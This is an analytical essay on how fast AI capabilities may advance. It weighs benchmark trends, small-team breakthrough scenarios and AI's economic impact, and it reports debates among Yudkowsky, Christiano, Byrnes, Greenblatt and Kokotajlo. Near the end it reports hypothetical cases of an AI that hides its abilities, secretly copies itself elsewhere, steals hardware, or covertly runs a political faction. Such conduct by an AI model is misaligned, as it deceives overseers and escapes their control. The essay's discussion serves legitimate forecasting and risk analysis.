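Todd suggested the 80% time horizon as a test of Anthropic's index, and expected Mythos to reach about 6 hours if the index was right. According to Naam, METR's estimate was 3 hours. This was half the figure Todd expected, but three times the one hour he gives for Opus 4.6. That is about 1.6 doublings in two months, compared with the half a doubling expected if the horizon doubled every four months. METR's tests therefore support some of the jump that Anthropic saw in its own models.

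Todd considered four explanations. First, Mythos might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up with its competitors. Second, Anthropic might have increased its training computation by an unusual amount that it couldn't repeat, which would fit the model's roughly fivefold price. Third, AI might be acquiring general skills for long tasks. Fourth, AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible.

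Anthropic's public releases over the next few months fit those two explanations better than a lasting acceleration. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July, both barely above the estimate for Mythos. However, METR later measured a faster trend on Anthropic's index when it included unreleased models, according to an online explainer by Globaia.

### Ordinary work

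Most of this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their training. Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the measure has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might miss a change.

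In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech studied a much broader range of work. They used GPT-4 to select tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the job then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

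The models reached that standard 60% of the time, and their success rate fell slowly as tasks got longer. Starting from 60%, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the rate by about 6.6 percentage points. The decline is much steeper on METR's tasks. With the slope the MIT team estimated from METR's data, the same increase would lower success from 60% to about 34%.

If AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, a modest improvement takes it from usually failing to usually succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, and the people who do that work may have little warning. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. If the success rate falls gradually, a modest improvement raises it a little on tasks of every length, which they call a rising tide. They found a rising tide in most kinds of work. The leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly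 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Neither pattern directly shows whether AI ability itself jumps. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) describes METR's results as evidence of "rapid surges", in which models go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. But steady progress in ability would also produce such surges if success rates rise steeply with ability.

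The team's separate estimates of success for each quarter are more relevant. They stayed reasonably close to a straight-line trend through a period that includes the arrival of reasoning models. They are too imprecise to rule out a step equal to a few months of progress, but they show no sign that performance on ordinary office work jumped as much as the ECI did. The study asked models to keep answers under 700 words and put all the necessary information in the prompt, so it left out work that involves editing files, using software or going back and forth with colleagues. It also does not cover models from 2026.

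The same data can suggest slow or very fast progress, depending on the unit. The failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, but the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than most estimates from METR's tests. The doubling is so fast mainly because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success rates greatly increases the length of task that AI completes 60% of the time. For this reason, the team prefers to report the change in success rates.

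### Does the measurement create the smoothness?

Scores on individual benchmarks often jump. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Around the benchmark's release in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. But on the ECI, Opus 5 was 6.6 points above Opus 4.6, almost exactly the gain expected at 14 points a year over the five and a half months between the two models.

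These results are compatible because Epoch AI's method relates capability to benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve. When the curve is steep, most of the rise from failure to success happens within a few points of capability. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark, and some are much steeper than others. Scores also depend on the software around the model, so they can jump without any change in the model's ability. Astra scored 63% with the Foundation's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's tools for managing what stays in the model's context.

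A combined index like the ECI can look smooth even if particular skills improve in jumps. If forty benchmarks leap at forty different times, their average rises steadily. A smooth ECI therefore doesn't rule out jumps in particular skills. A sudden gain in hacking ability, for example, could be very important and hardly move the index. But averaging would not hide a general jump, because scores would rise on most benchmarks at once. The ECI did show a sizeable step when reasoning models arrived, so it isn't smooth by construction.

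The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. People usually write new benchmarks to be just too hard for current models, and focus on skills that are easy to score. AI companies then train on similar problems. As a result, the ECI and the time horizon are both biased towards code and mathematics, so the 2024 speed-up in one doesn't independently confirm the speed-up in the other. The weight each benchmark gets is also partly arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, even with the same models.

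Benchmark progress may also fail to carry over to real work. Naam compares METR's figures with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the 80% horizon was only about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was much like the period as a whole. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that benchmark results can rise steadily while the time AI can work unaided on real research changes little. This is a reason to doubt that progress is as fast as benchmarks suggest, but not to think that they have missed a jump, since OpenAI's data don't show one either.

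Test ceilings, however, could hide a jump in AI capabilities. If an AI solves nearly everything in a test, a much better AI can score only slightly higher. METR's series has already reached this point, and could not distinguish an AI with a horizon of 50 hours from one with a horizon of 500. Nguyen and Fithian add that even if METR wrote longer tasks, difficulty might not keep rising with length as it has so far. The ECI has more room because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks, but its scores for the strongest models depend on the few tests that those models haven't yet mastered. The evidence against a general jump equal to several years of progress is therefore strong for 2023 to 2025, and somewhat weaker for 2026.

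## A sudden insight by a small team

In the scenario Yudkowsky defended in 2008, a few researchers understand something about intelligence that nobody else does, and they write a program that uses it to improve its own design. According to *Hard Takeoff*, the program has to understand AI theory to do this, because editing its own source code is not enough. Most of the gain comes from better design, so the group can start with modest hardware, and the program improves too quickly for rivals to copy it.

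How capable the program must be at the start is less clear. Yudkowsky discussed the minimal conditions for an intelligence explosion in a section of his 2013 paper but left the question open. He did think that Good required far too much by starting with a machine that already surpasses every human. According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky also considered human brains very inefficient, and human institutions even more so, which would make human researchers easy to beat.

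Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry, and Christiano has cited this as a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's judgement about how science works. Byrnes at first reported that Christiano had called this expectation a failed prediction. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* corrected him, saying that Christiano had listed it beside a failed prediction about the Higgs boson, but only as a view Yudkowsky held. Nobody has yet built the kind of AI Yudkowsky was talking about, so his expectation can't yet be called a failed prediction.

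Still, if AI progress works this way, there should be signs of it by now. We would expect money to matter little. We would expect the group with the idea to keep it secret, or other groups to miss its value. We would also expect teams to differ widely in what they can do because they differ in what they understand, and systems built without the idea to be weak. A defender can reply that these predictions apply only to the last insight, not to the smaller ones before it. The record then would not count against the scenario, but the defender would have to give up the claim that AI progress in general depends on a few people's insights.

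### Spending, secrecy and leads

OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts current training runs at 10²⁶ operations. A commenter under Byrnes's post put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at about $200,000. At that price, the computing for a run of 10²⁶ would cost roughly $67 million. That leaves out salaries, failed experiments and training data, and Byrnes says that companies spend billions of dollars a year on data written by human experts.

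A commenter under *Hard Takeoff* anticipated part of the reason. The commenter thought Yudkowsky was treating AI as something that people mostly write in code. They suspected that a working AI's code would be fairly short and already well optimised, and that a learning process would then build the mind itself. Language models fit this description well. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey their core, but their abilities come from training. An AI that improved that core would usually need another training run to benefit, so self-improvement costs much more than it would for a program written by hand.

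AI developers now keep much of their work secret, more or less as the scenario implies. When Byrnes asked what the improvements in language models since 2019 were, Greenblatt answered that much of this is proprietary and that outsiders have a poor understanding of the improvements made after GPT-3. He suggested reading the paper on DeepSeek-V3, a model whose Chinese developer published its methods.

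But secrecy has not produced long leads. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have traded first place on the ECI since 2023, and even OpenAI's lead from the first reasoning models lasted only months. The top-ranked model also does not always lead in every area. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics but not on software engineering.

Teams with less computing power also catch up, though estimates of how quickly vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the computation needed to reach an already achieved level falls. One way of averaging the data gives a factor of 60 a year and another gives 16. The author forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At a factor of 20, a team with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's current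 model in about nine months. At the more usual estimate of 3 a year, it would take about two years. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the paper's result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used extra computing power to make up for inefficient methods.

However, catching up is much easier than leading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which seven years later matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, a price almost anyone can afford. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 of this 600-fold saving and better data for a factor of 8, and Karpathy didn't have to invent either. Small developers can also train their models on the outputs of larger models, which helps them catch up with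 the leaders but not overtake them.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

If progress came from thousands of small improvements, a small team could hardly outpace the industry, because it would have to make most of them itself. It would have a better chance if progress came from a few large ideas. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that saving to particular ideas.

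Researchers took a small modern language model and swapped its newer components for older ones to see how much more computation it needed. Most of the newer components each reduced computation by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9, because their effects partly overlap.

The team then trained two designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). One was the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, which reads text one piece at a time. The other was the *transformer*, which processes a whole passage at once and underlies today's language models. For an easy target, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer, and for a harder one 29 times. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening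 gap to the training budgets of 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 budgets | Share of the total saving |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale, so a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. Epoch AI's figure is 6.5 times the total. The gap might come from better data, many small ideas that the team did not test, or errors in the extrapolation.

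On this account, one idea produced most of the improvement in algorithms, which fits the small-team variant better than most of its critics would expect. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is less smooth than the usual exponential curves suggest. But the large compute savings appear only at large compute budgets. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny training run by current standards, algorithms may have improved by only about a factor of 20 over the whole period, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware in ten years. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought calculates that from 2017 to 2025 algorithms improved 21,400-fold for developers whose compute budgets grew with the field, but 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

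*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the extreme case in a formula. Let *T* be the computation used in training, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *C* the resulting capability. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so a better algorithm helps everybody in proportion. If instead

C = min(A, T) × T

then raising *A* above *T* achieves nothing. A small team with a brilliant algorithm would be no better off than with a mediocre one until it had the computing power to use it.

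The same paper offers another explanation, though. Developers may have found ideas that work well at large scale because they were working at that scale and looking for such ideas. If so, the history reflects where people searched, and a small team might still find ideas that work well on little hardware.

The result is also uncertain because it extrapolates from very small models to budgets many thousands of times larger. People have spent far less effort tuning LSTMs than transformers, which may exaggerate the gap. The study ends in 2023, so it omits reasoning models. The smaller ideas in the table may not be small, either. Gundlach and colleagues credit *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with a factor of 2, but Forethought cites two studies that estimate factors of 7 and 20 at larger budgets.

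### The transformer

The transformer is the best evidence that a few people can change the whole field. Eight people, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, and trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight processors. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at that year's typical compute budgets. Those budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so the gain equaled about three years of growth in computing power. A forecaster in 2016 who expected only steady refinement of LSTMs would have been badly wrong.

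The rest of the transformer's history looks much less like Yudkowsky's scenario. The first transformers translated sentences well but could not do AI research. GPT-4 did not arrive until 2023, and in the years between, the design's advantage grew because companies kept buying more computing power. The design also built on earlier work, since researchers had already been using attention, its main ingredient, in machine translation for about three years. Google, the inventors' employer, published the design and then had to compete with others who had read the paper.

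Forethought thinks that an idea like the transformer becomes harder to miss as computing power grows, so a team that found one in secret might not keep its lead for long. If everyone had overlooked the transformer until 2026, even a very badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and someone else would soon notice. A small team might also fail to recognise what it had. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea can look modest in small experiments, and that some ideas might even make small models worse. Both points favour well-funded developers, who may also make such discoveries themselves.

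### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes defends the small-team variant by arguing that language models will never become superintelligent, however much training or supporting software people add, and that some other design will. He expects this design to resemble the learning algorithm of the human brain. His defence therefore doesn't depend on the history of language models, and if he is right, the cost of training them has no bearing on the cost of superhuman AI.

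Byrnes's main evidence is the cerebral cortex. It consists of roughly 100 million similar units, starts out more or less random, and learns nearly everything it can do. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used that one design, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found, despite decades of work.

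He then makes two unusual guesses. The first is that a single gaming graphics card could train such an AI to human level, with about a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. That would be 2 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $13,000 at the commenter's price. In practice he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this.

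Byrnes's other guess is that once the new design does anything impressive, people will need at most about 30 person-years of work to make it superintelligent. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, allows millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes argues that language models became useful early because they got human knowledge easily, by imitating what people write, whereas a brain-like AI would have to build up its understanding, as children do. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, and Byrnes doubts that a language model trained without any grammatical text would do so. By the time a brain-like AI could compete with language models, it would have solved most of the hard problems. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which had a long way to go to reach the level of a skilled human player but then needed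 little extra work to far surpass human players.

AI would then go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and might do so within a single training run. Self-improvement could speed this up but isn't necessary. Byrnes departs from Yudkowsky here, because he thinks that any AI good enough to do excellent AI research will already be good at everything else, so the critical part of the takeoff will be over before the self-improvement loop begins.

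Such a design could exist even though nobody has found it, despite the money on offer. Byrnes concedes that large, sudden and valuable breakthroughs are rare, but they do happen. People could have put wheels on suitcases long before they did. The Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has carried a million-dollar prize for years and might still have a short proof.

### Poor versions first, and on large computers

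Greenblatt, replying under the post, accepts that a new design might replace language models. If human-level AI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that language models will be the main route to AI that can fully automate AI research. But he expects even a very different design to work badly before it works well. Its first versions might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts. Somebody with a huge cluster could run them long before anybody could match top experts on a gaming card, and Greenblatt thinks the cluster's owner would be automating large parts of AI research more than a year earlier.

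This seems a stronger objection than saying that somebody would have found the idea already. It applies even if the idea is new and surprising, as long as efficiency improves in stages. Large companies would also have strong reasons to combine an early version with their language models, which would make its arrival even more gradual.

Greenblatt disputes the game-playing analogy. From published training curves, he estimates that ten times the computation raised AlphaZero-style programs by 2 to 4 standard deviations of skill among human Go players. Going from a skilled player to far above the best would then take 30 to 300 times as much computation. That increase is small for a company with a spare data centre, but not for a team with one graphics card. Chess and Go programs had also taken years to pass through the human range, and earlier ones relied heavily on human games and rules of thumb.

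Byrnes answers that a takeoff can be gradual only if something slows it down. Greater speed, more artificial neurons and more copies could all make up for weaknesses elsewhere, but they are easy to add. A gradualist therefore has to name an ingredient that is slow to improve, and without which hundreds of person-years of work could produce impressive results but not superintelligence. He can't think of one. He adds that once people understood the brain in outline, they could quickly find the missing tricks in the some 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already written on its details.

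Another commenter suggested that there might be about twenty separate discoveries. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably contains many parts that help individually. Researchers might need several of these parts to build a moderately capable AI, then spend years finding the rest. Someone else replied with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it through many cruder machines that each worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

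The steam engine shows that people won't necessarily progress gradually when they copy something that evolved gradually. It doesn't show that the last pieces will come quickly, as Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years requires. A compact design can still take a long time to find and get right. Greenblatt's example is language models, whose core is short but took many years of research.

Byrnes returned to this point in 2026 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Drawing on Gundlach and colleagues, he argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps a factor of 10, excluding the transformer itself and the correction to the balance of model size and data. He takes this as a sign that once people know what they are trying to build, they soon get close to the best way of building it. If so, a brain-like AI would not need the long series of refinements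 that Greenblatt expects. Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training language models and that the analogy isn't strong evidence either way.

It is weaker than he suggests, because his factor of 10 leaves out better data, methods for handling long texts, and reasoning, all large sources of improvement that he counts elsewhere. He argues that a brain-like AI wouldn't depend on training data, which is fair on his assumptions, but it would presumably need its own equivalents of the other two. His best reply is that training runs would be small enough for a team to test ideas in days rather than months. So the argument depends on his guess about hardware, which rests on his views about what the brain computes. Others interpret the brain differently. One commenter quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets.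 The commenter adds that several rivals to the transformer have matched it without clearly beating it. That could mean the remaining gains come from scale, or only that the rivals share the same limitation.

### The 3% estimate

Greenblatt's estimate of about 3% is for a narrower event than Byrnes's scenario. In that event, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip that many companies used to train language models, builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The team must do this before any larger, better-resourced group creates powerful AI. He also assumes that other developers aren't deliberately holding back for a long period, for instance because governments have told them to. Greenblatt calls 3% his rough personal view and says he would forecast a slightly higher number out of deference to people who find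 the scenario more likely.

The ten H100s Byrnes expects are well under the hardware limit of 32, but the time limit excludes part of the range he allows. That range runs from almost no time to two years, so a small team that took six months would fit his account but fall outside Greenblatt's 3%. Greenblatt must therefore give the broader scenario at least 3%, and perhaps much more. Two people could agree on Greenblatt's figure and still disagree about how worrying small teams are.

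### Whether it could still happen

The record counts most clearly against the idea that small groups would develop AI from the start. Several companies in a large industry built models that can write, program and solve olympiad problems, at great expense and at about the same time. Earlier models were weaker but of the same kind, and people paid for those too. All of this would have been considerably less likely, though still possible, if insight mattered far more than resources. The transformer weakens this conclusion because it shows that one insight can be worth years of spending, but the companies that could spend the most still gained the most from it.

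AI progress to 2026 counts much less against the claim that a small team could still cause a fast takeoff through a sudden insight. Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that the new design was probably 5 to 25 years away. His forecast implies no visible sign of it by late 2026, so the lack of one is almost no evidence against him. Greenblatt's 2:1 update is similarly modest.

Byrnes's view does, however, require language models to stall before they reach superintelligence, and he expected to find out fairly soon whether they would. They have kept improving at the faster rate that began in 2024, which makes a stall somewhat less likely. Benchmarks don't settle whether they will stall, because his own example of what language models will never do is to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If they do get that far, a small team with a better design could still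 appear, but it would have to overtake companies that already had superhuman AI working for them.

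## Superhuman AI with no economic impact before it

A takeoff could also surprise the world without any secret insight. In this scenario, large companies may improve AI steadily and in public, but AI changes little outside the laboratory until it is superhuman, either because weaker AI isn't useful enough to sell or because laws and slow-moving organisations keep it out of use.

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about how useful AI would be before it became superhuman, mainly using chimpanzees as an example. Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world, so an AI with nearly all the right parts might also achieve almost nothing. Christiano answered that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies design AI to be useful and will sell whatever partly works. Yudkowsky thought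 this explained why AI might develop differently but didn't justify confidence that it would.

He put more weight on slow adoption. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and then wait years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He thought the same was true of aeroplanes, medical technology and houses. In his view, an improvement brings economic gains only if it is large enough to get around the rules. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early online currency, would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal, but Bitcoin could operate despite the authorities. He therefore expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The 5% was a loose figure, and Christiano put actual growth at 3% to 4%.

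Yudkowsky did not rule out earlier profits, though. He said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years without being superhuman. By then he could imagine self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry. But he called it "pretty darn prohibited" on his model for the world to invest trillions of dollars in AI, and probably earn trillions from it, before the end. So the strict claim that weaker AI will have no noticeable effect goes further than the view he defended in 2021.

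Christiano doubted that regulation could hold back so much. Companies could use AI to improve factories, solar panels, robots, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some countries might refuse to build these things, but he thought it unlikely that all would.

### A test based on world output

Christiano's test requires a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts quotes a companion prediction, that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. To double in *n* years, output has to grow by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year:

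| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 23 years | 3.1%, the forecast for 2026 |

The growth can be uneven. Four years at 5%, 10%, 25% and 40% would also double output, and would look like the start of much faster growth. Christiano reasoned that AI capable of producing 100% growth will come a few years after AI capable of producing about 50%. If the test fails, the world economy will have gone from fairly ordinary growth to doubling in a year with little in between.

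### Revenue, adoption, jobs and growth

OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) reports a figure of nearly $70 billion, which is less certain because it comes from unnamed sources. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) puts Anthropic's at over $65 billion at the end of July. If both are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion.

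This is more than even Christiano seems to have expected. In 2021 he guessed that income from coding assistants might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. At that rate, $10 million in 2022 would grow to $160 million in 2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is more than 800 times that, though they sell much else besides coding assistants.

Investment has grown even larger. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to spend $725 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Not all of this is for AI, but another year of such growth would take their annual spending past $1 trillion. Investment on the scale Yudkowsky thought nearly impossible is therefore close, but revenue is still far short of the trillions Christiano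 expected.

Only about 22% of US firms used AI in 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same Census Bureau question, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year before. But the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%.

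The effects on work are uneven too. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) did not find a general loss of jobs, but it found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), expects AI eventually to improve, downgrade or eliminate about 40% of jobs worldwide, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

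In software, a large productivity gain can shrink before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Regulation, which Yudkowsky blamed for this kind of loss, barely applies to most software. Writing the code was evidently only one of several limits on how much useful software people got.

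World growth has not sped up. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) gives the IMF's October figures as 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. That is about 10% over three years, whereas Christiano's test requires 100% over four. The war in the Middle East has pushed up oil prices, and The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that strong AI investment has offset some of the damage. Growth without AI would presumably have been lower, but nobody can observe that.

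The United States has not seen a surge either. Its economy grew at annual rates of 2.5% and 2.2% in the first two quarters of 2026, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026), and at 3.4% in the third, according to the official first estimate in BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026). Such estimates can change substantially when revised, as the second-quarter figure did from an earlier estimate of 1.5%.

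AI accounts for some of the third-quarter growth. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%. But American companies import much of this equipment, and statisticians subtract imports when calculating US output. In the second quarter, consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew by 4.6%, more than twice as fast as the economy.

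Countries that make AI hardware count it as output. The IMF forecasts that Taiwan's economy will grow 10.7% in 2026, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026). Even at that rate, an economy would take almost seven years to double. Taiwan's growth comes from building hardware for AI, which is different from AI doing more of the world's work. The IMF says it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand will lead to faster productivity growth, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). The boost to growth could reverse if AI disappoints investors. Mint describes an IMF scenario in which US shares fall by 20% and world growth falls well below the main forecast.

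### How both sides could turn out wrong

The variant in which AI has no economic impact until it is superhuman is false as stated, because AI has already had noticeable effects on investment, company revenue and some kinds of work. But Yudkowsky's narrower prediction about total output has held so far. If superhuman AI arrived next year, it would arrive in a world economy growing at about its usual rate.

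Christiano's test requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and there may not be time for that. For output to double over 2026–2029, given the IMF's figures for the first two years, it would have to grow by 37% in both 2028 and 2029. So people who expect AI to double the economy in 2030 alone should probably expect the test to fail. If the one-year doubling comes in the late 2030s, there is plenty of time for a four-year doubling first.

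Christiano later raised his estimate of the chance that the test would fail from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though he expected most failures to be near misses. A simple model of his shows why. It assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output is set at 1, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would be enough to complete the doubling, so the test would succeed.

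Now suppose that AI output quadruples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 0.5 to 2 and the total rises from 1.5 to 3. Over the previous four years, the total had grown by only about half, so the test fails. AI output grows equally smoothly in both cases, and the result changes only because it grows a little faster in this one.

OpenAI's revenue has at least tripled each year, which puts it near this boundary, but revenue is a poor measure of what AI produces. AI also usually works alongside people instead of replacing them outright. Christiano expected this to make takeoff slower than in his model, because people and AI produce more together than they would separately. He thought the test would very likely succeed if AI revenue first reached tens of trillions of dollars. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, where it is now, he thought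 the result would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

Ordinary world growth in 2026 is weak evidence about whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right, because the AI industry is too small to affect it much. Revenue of $135 billion is a little over 0.1% of world output. If that revenue tripled every year and all of it were new output, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.7 in the second and 2 in the third.

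### Whether output is the right measure

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. New AI abilities could cause both that loss and faster growth, but the abilities responsible may differ, and so may the delays before each effect.

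For AI to speed up the whole economy, companies would have to design new products, build factories and automate many jobs with AI that costs less than the workers. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most of those jobs, but it might be able to secretly run a political faction. A dangerous AI might only have to persuade leaders that the existing safeguards were good enough. Rival governments might also keep their best systems to themselves, in which case the technology would hardly affect the market.

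Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't grow much faster until the Industrial Revolution. Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which he considered very fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo pointed to estimates of world output that show no clear break before 1700, but he accepted that the precedent was weaker than he had thought.

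Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argues that AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy a system widely in the months or years before a much better one existed. He also treats growth as a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage.

The evidence on delays is mixed. AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly, as Christiano's argument would suggest, but the studies of software and company earnings show that sales can far outpace results. AI researchers seem to expect a long delay. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different wording can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, much less than the 69-year gap.

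Output is also hard to measure when some things become far cheaper than others. Suppose AI makes half of a basket of goods, measured by cost, and people make the other half. If the AI half becomes ten times cheaper, the price of the whole basket falls by 45%. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the price falls by almost 50%. An enormous further improvement in AI would therefore barely change the basket's price. Statisticians update their baskets as spending changes, but they then give very little weight to goods that have become almost free.

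Christiano's test is still useful despite these objections. A four-year doubling caused by AI would be strong evidence against the view that weak AI can't overcome the barriers to adoption. But its absence wouldn't show that AI was weak or that a takeoff was far away, so people who wait for it as a warning may wait too long.

### Strong AI inside the laboratory first

A weaker version of the scenario fits the evidence much better. In it, companies earn a great deal from each generation of AI, but they use the decisive system internally before they release it. By then, customers already depend on earlier systems.

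Yudkowsky sketched such a case in 2021. A company uses an AI in a dozen internal experiments, where it helps a little with building smaller AIs. The company then has the next generation improve itself, likes the result and gives it ten times the computing power. This produces a more general system. The new system realises that it should hide its abilities, secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals enough hardware to become superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility, but he generally expected prototypes to be far ahead of products. For example, the company that ended the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

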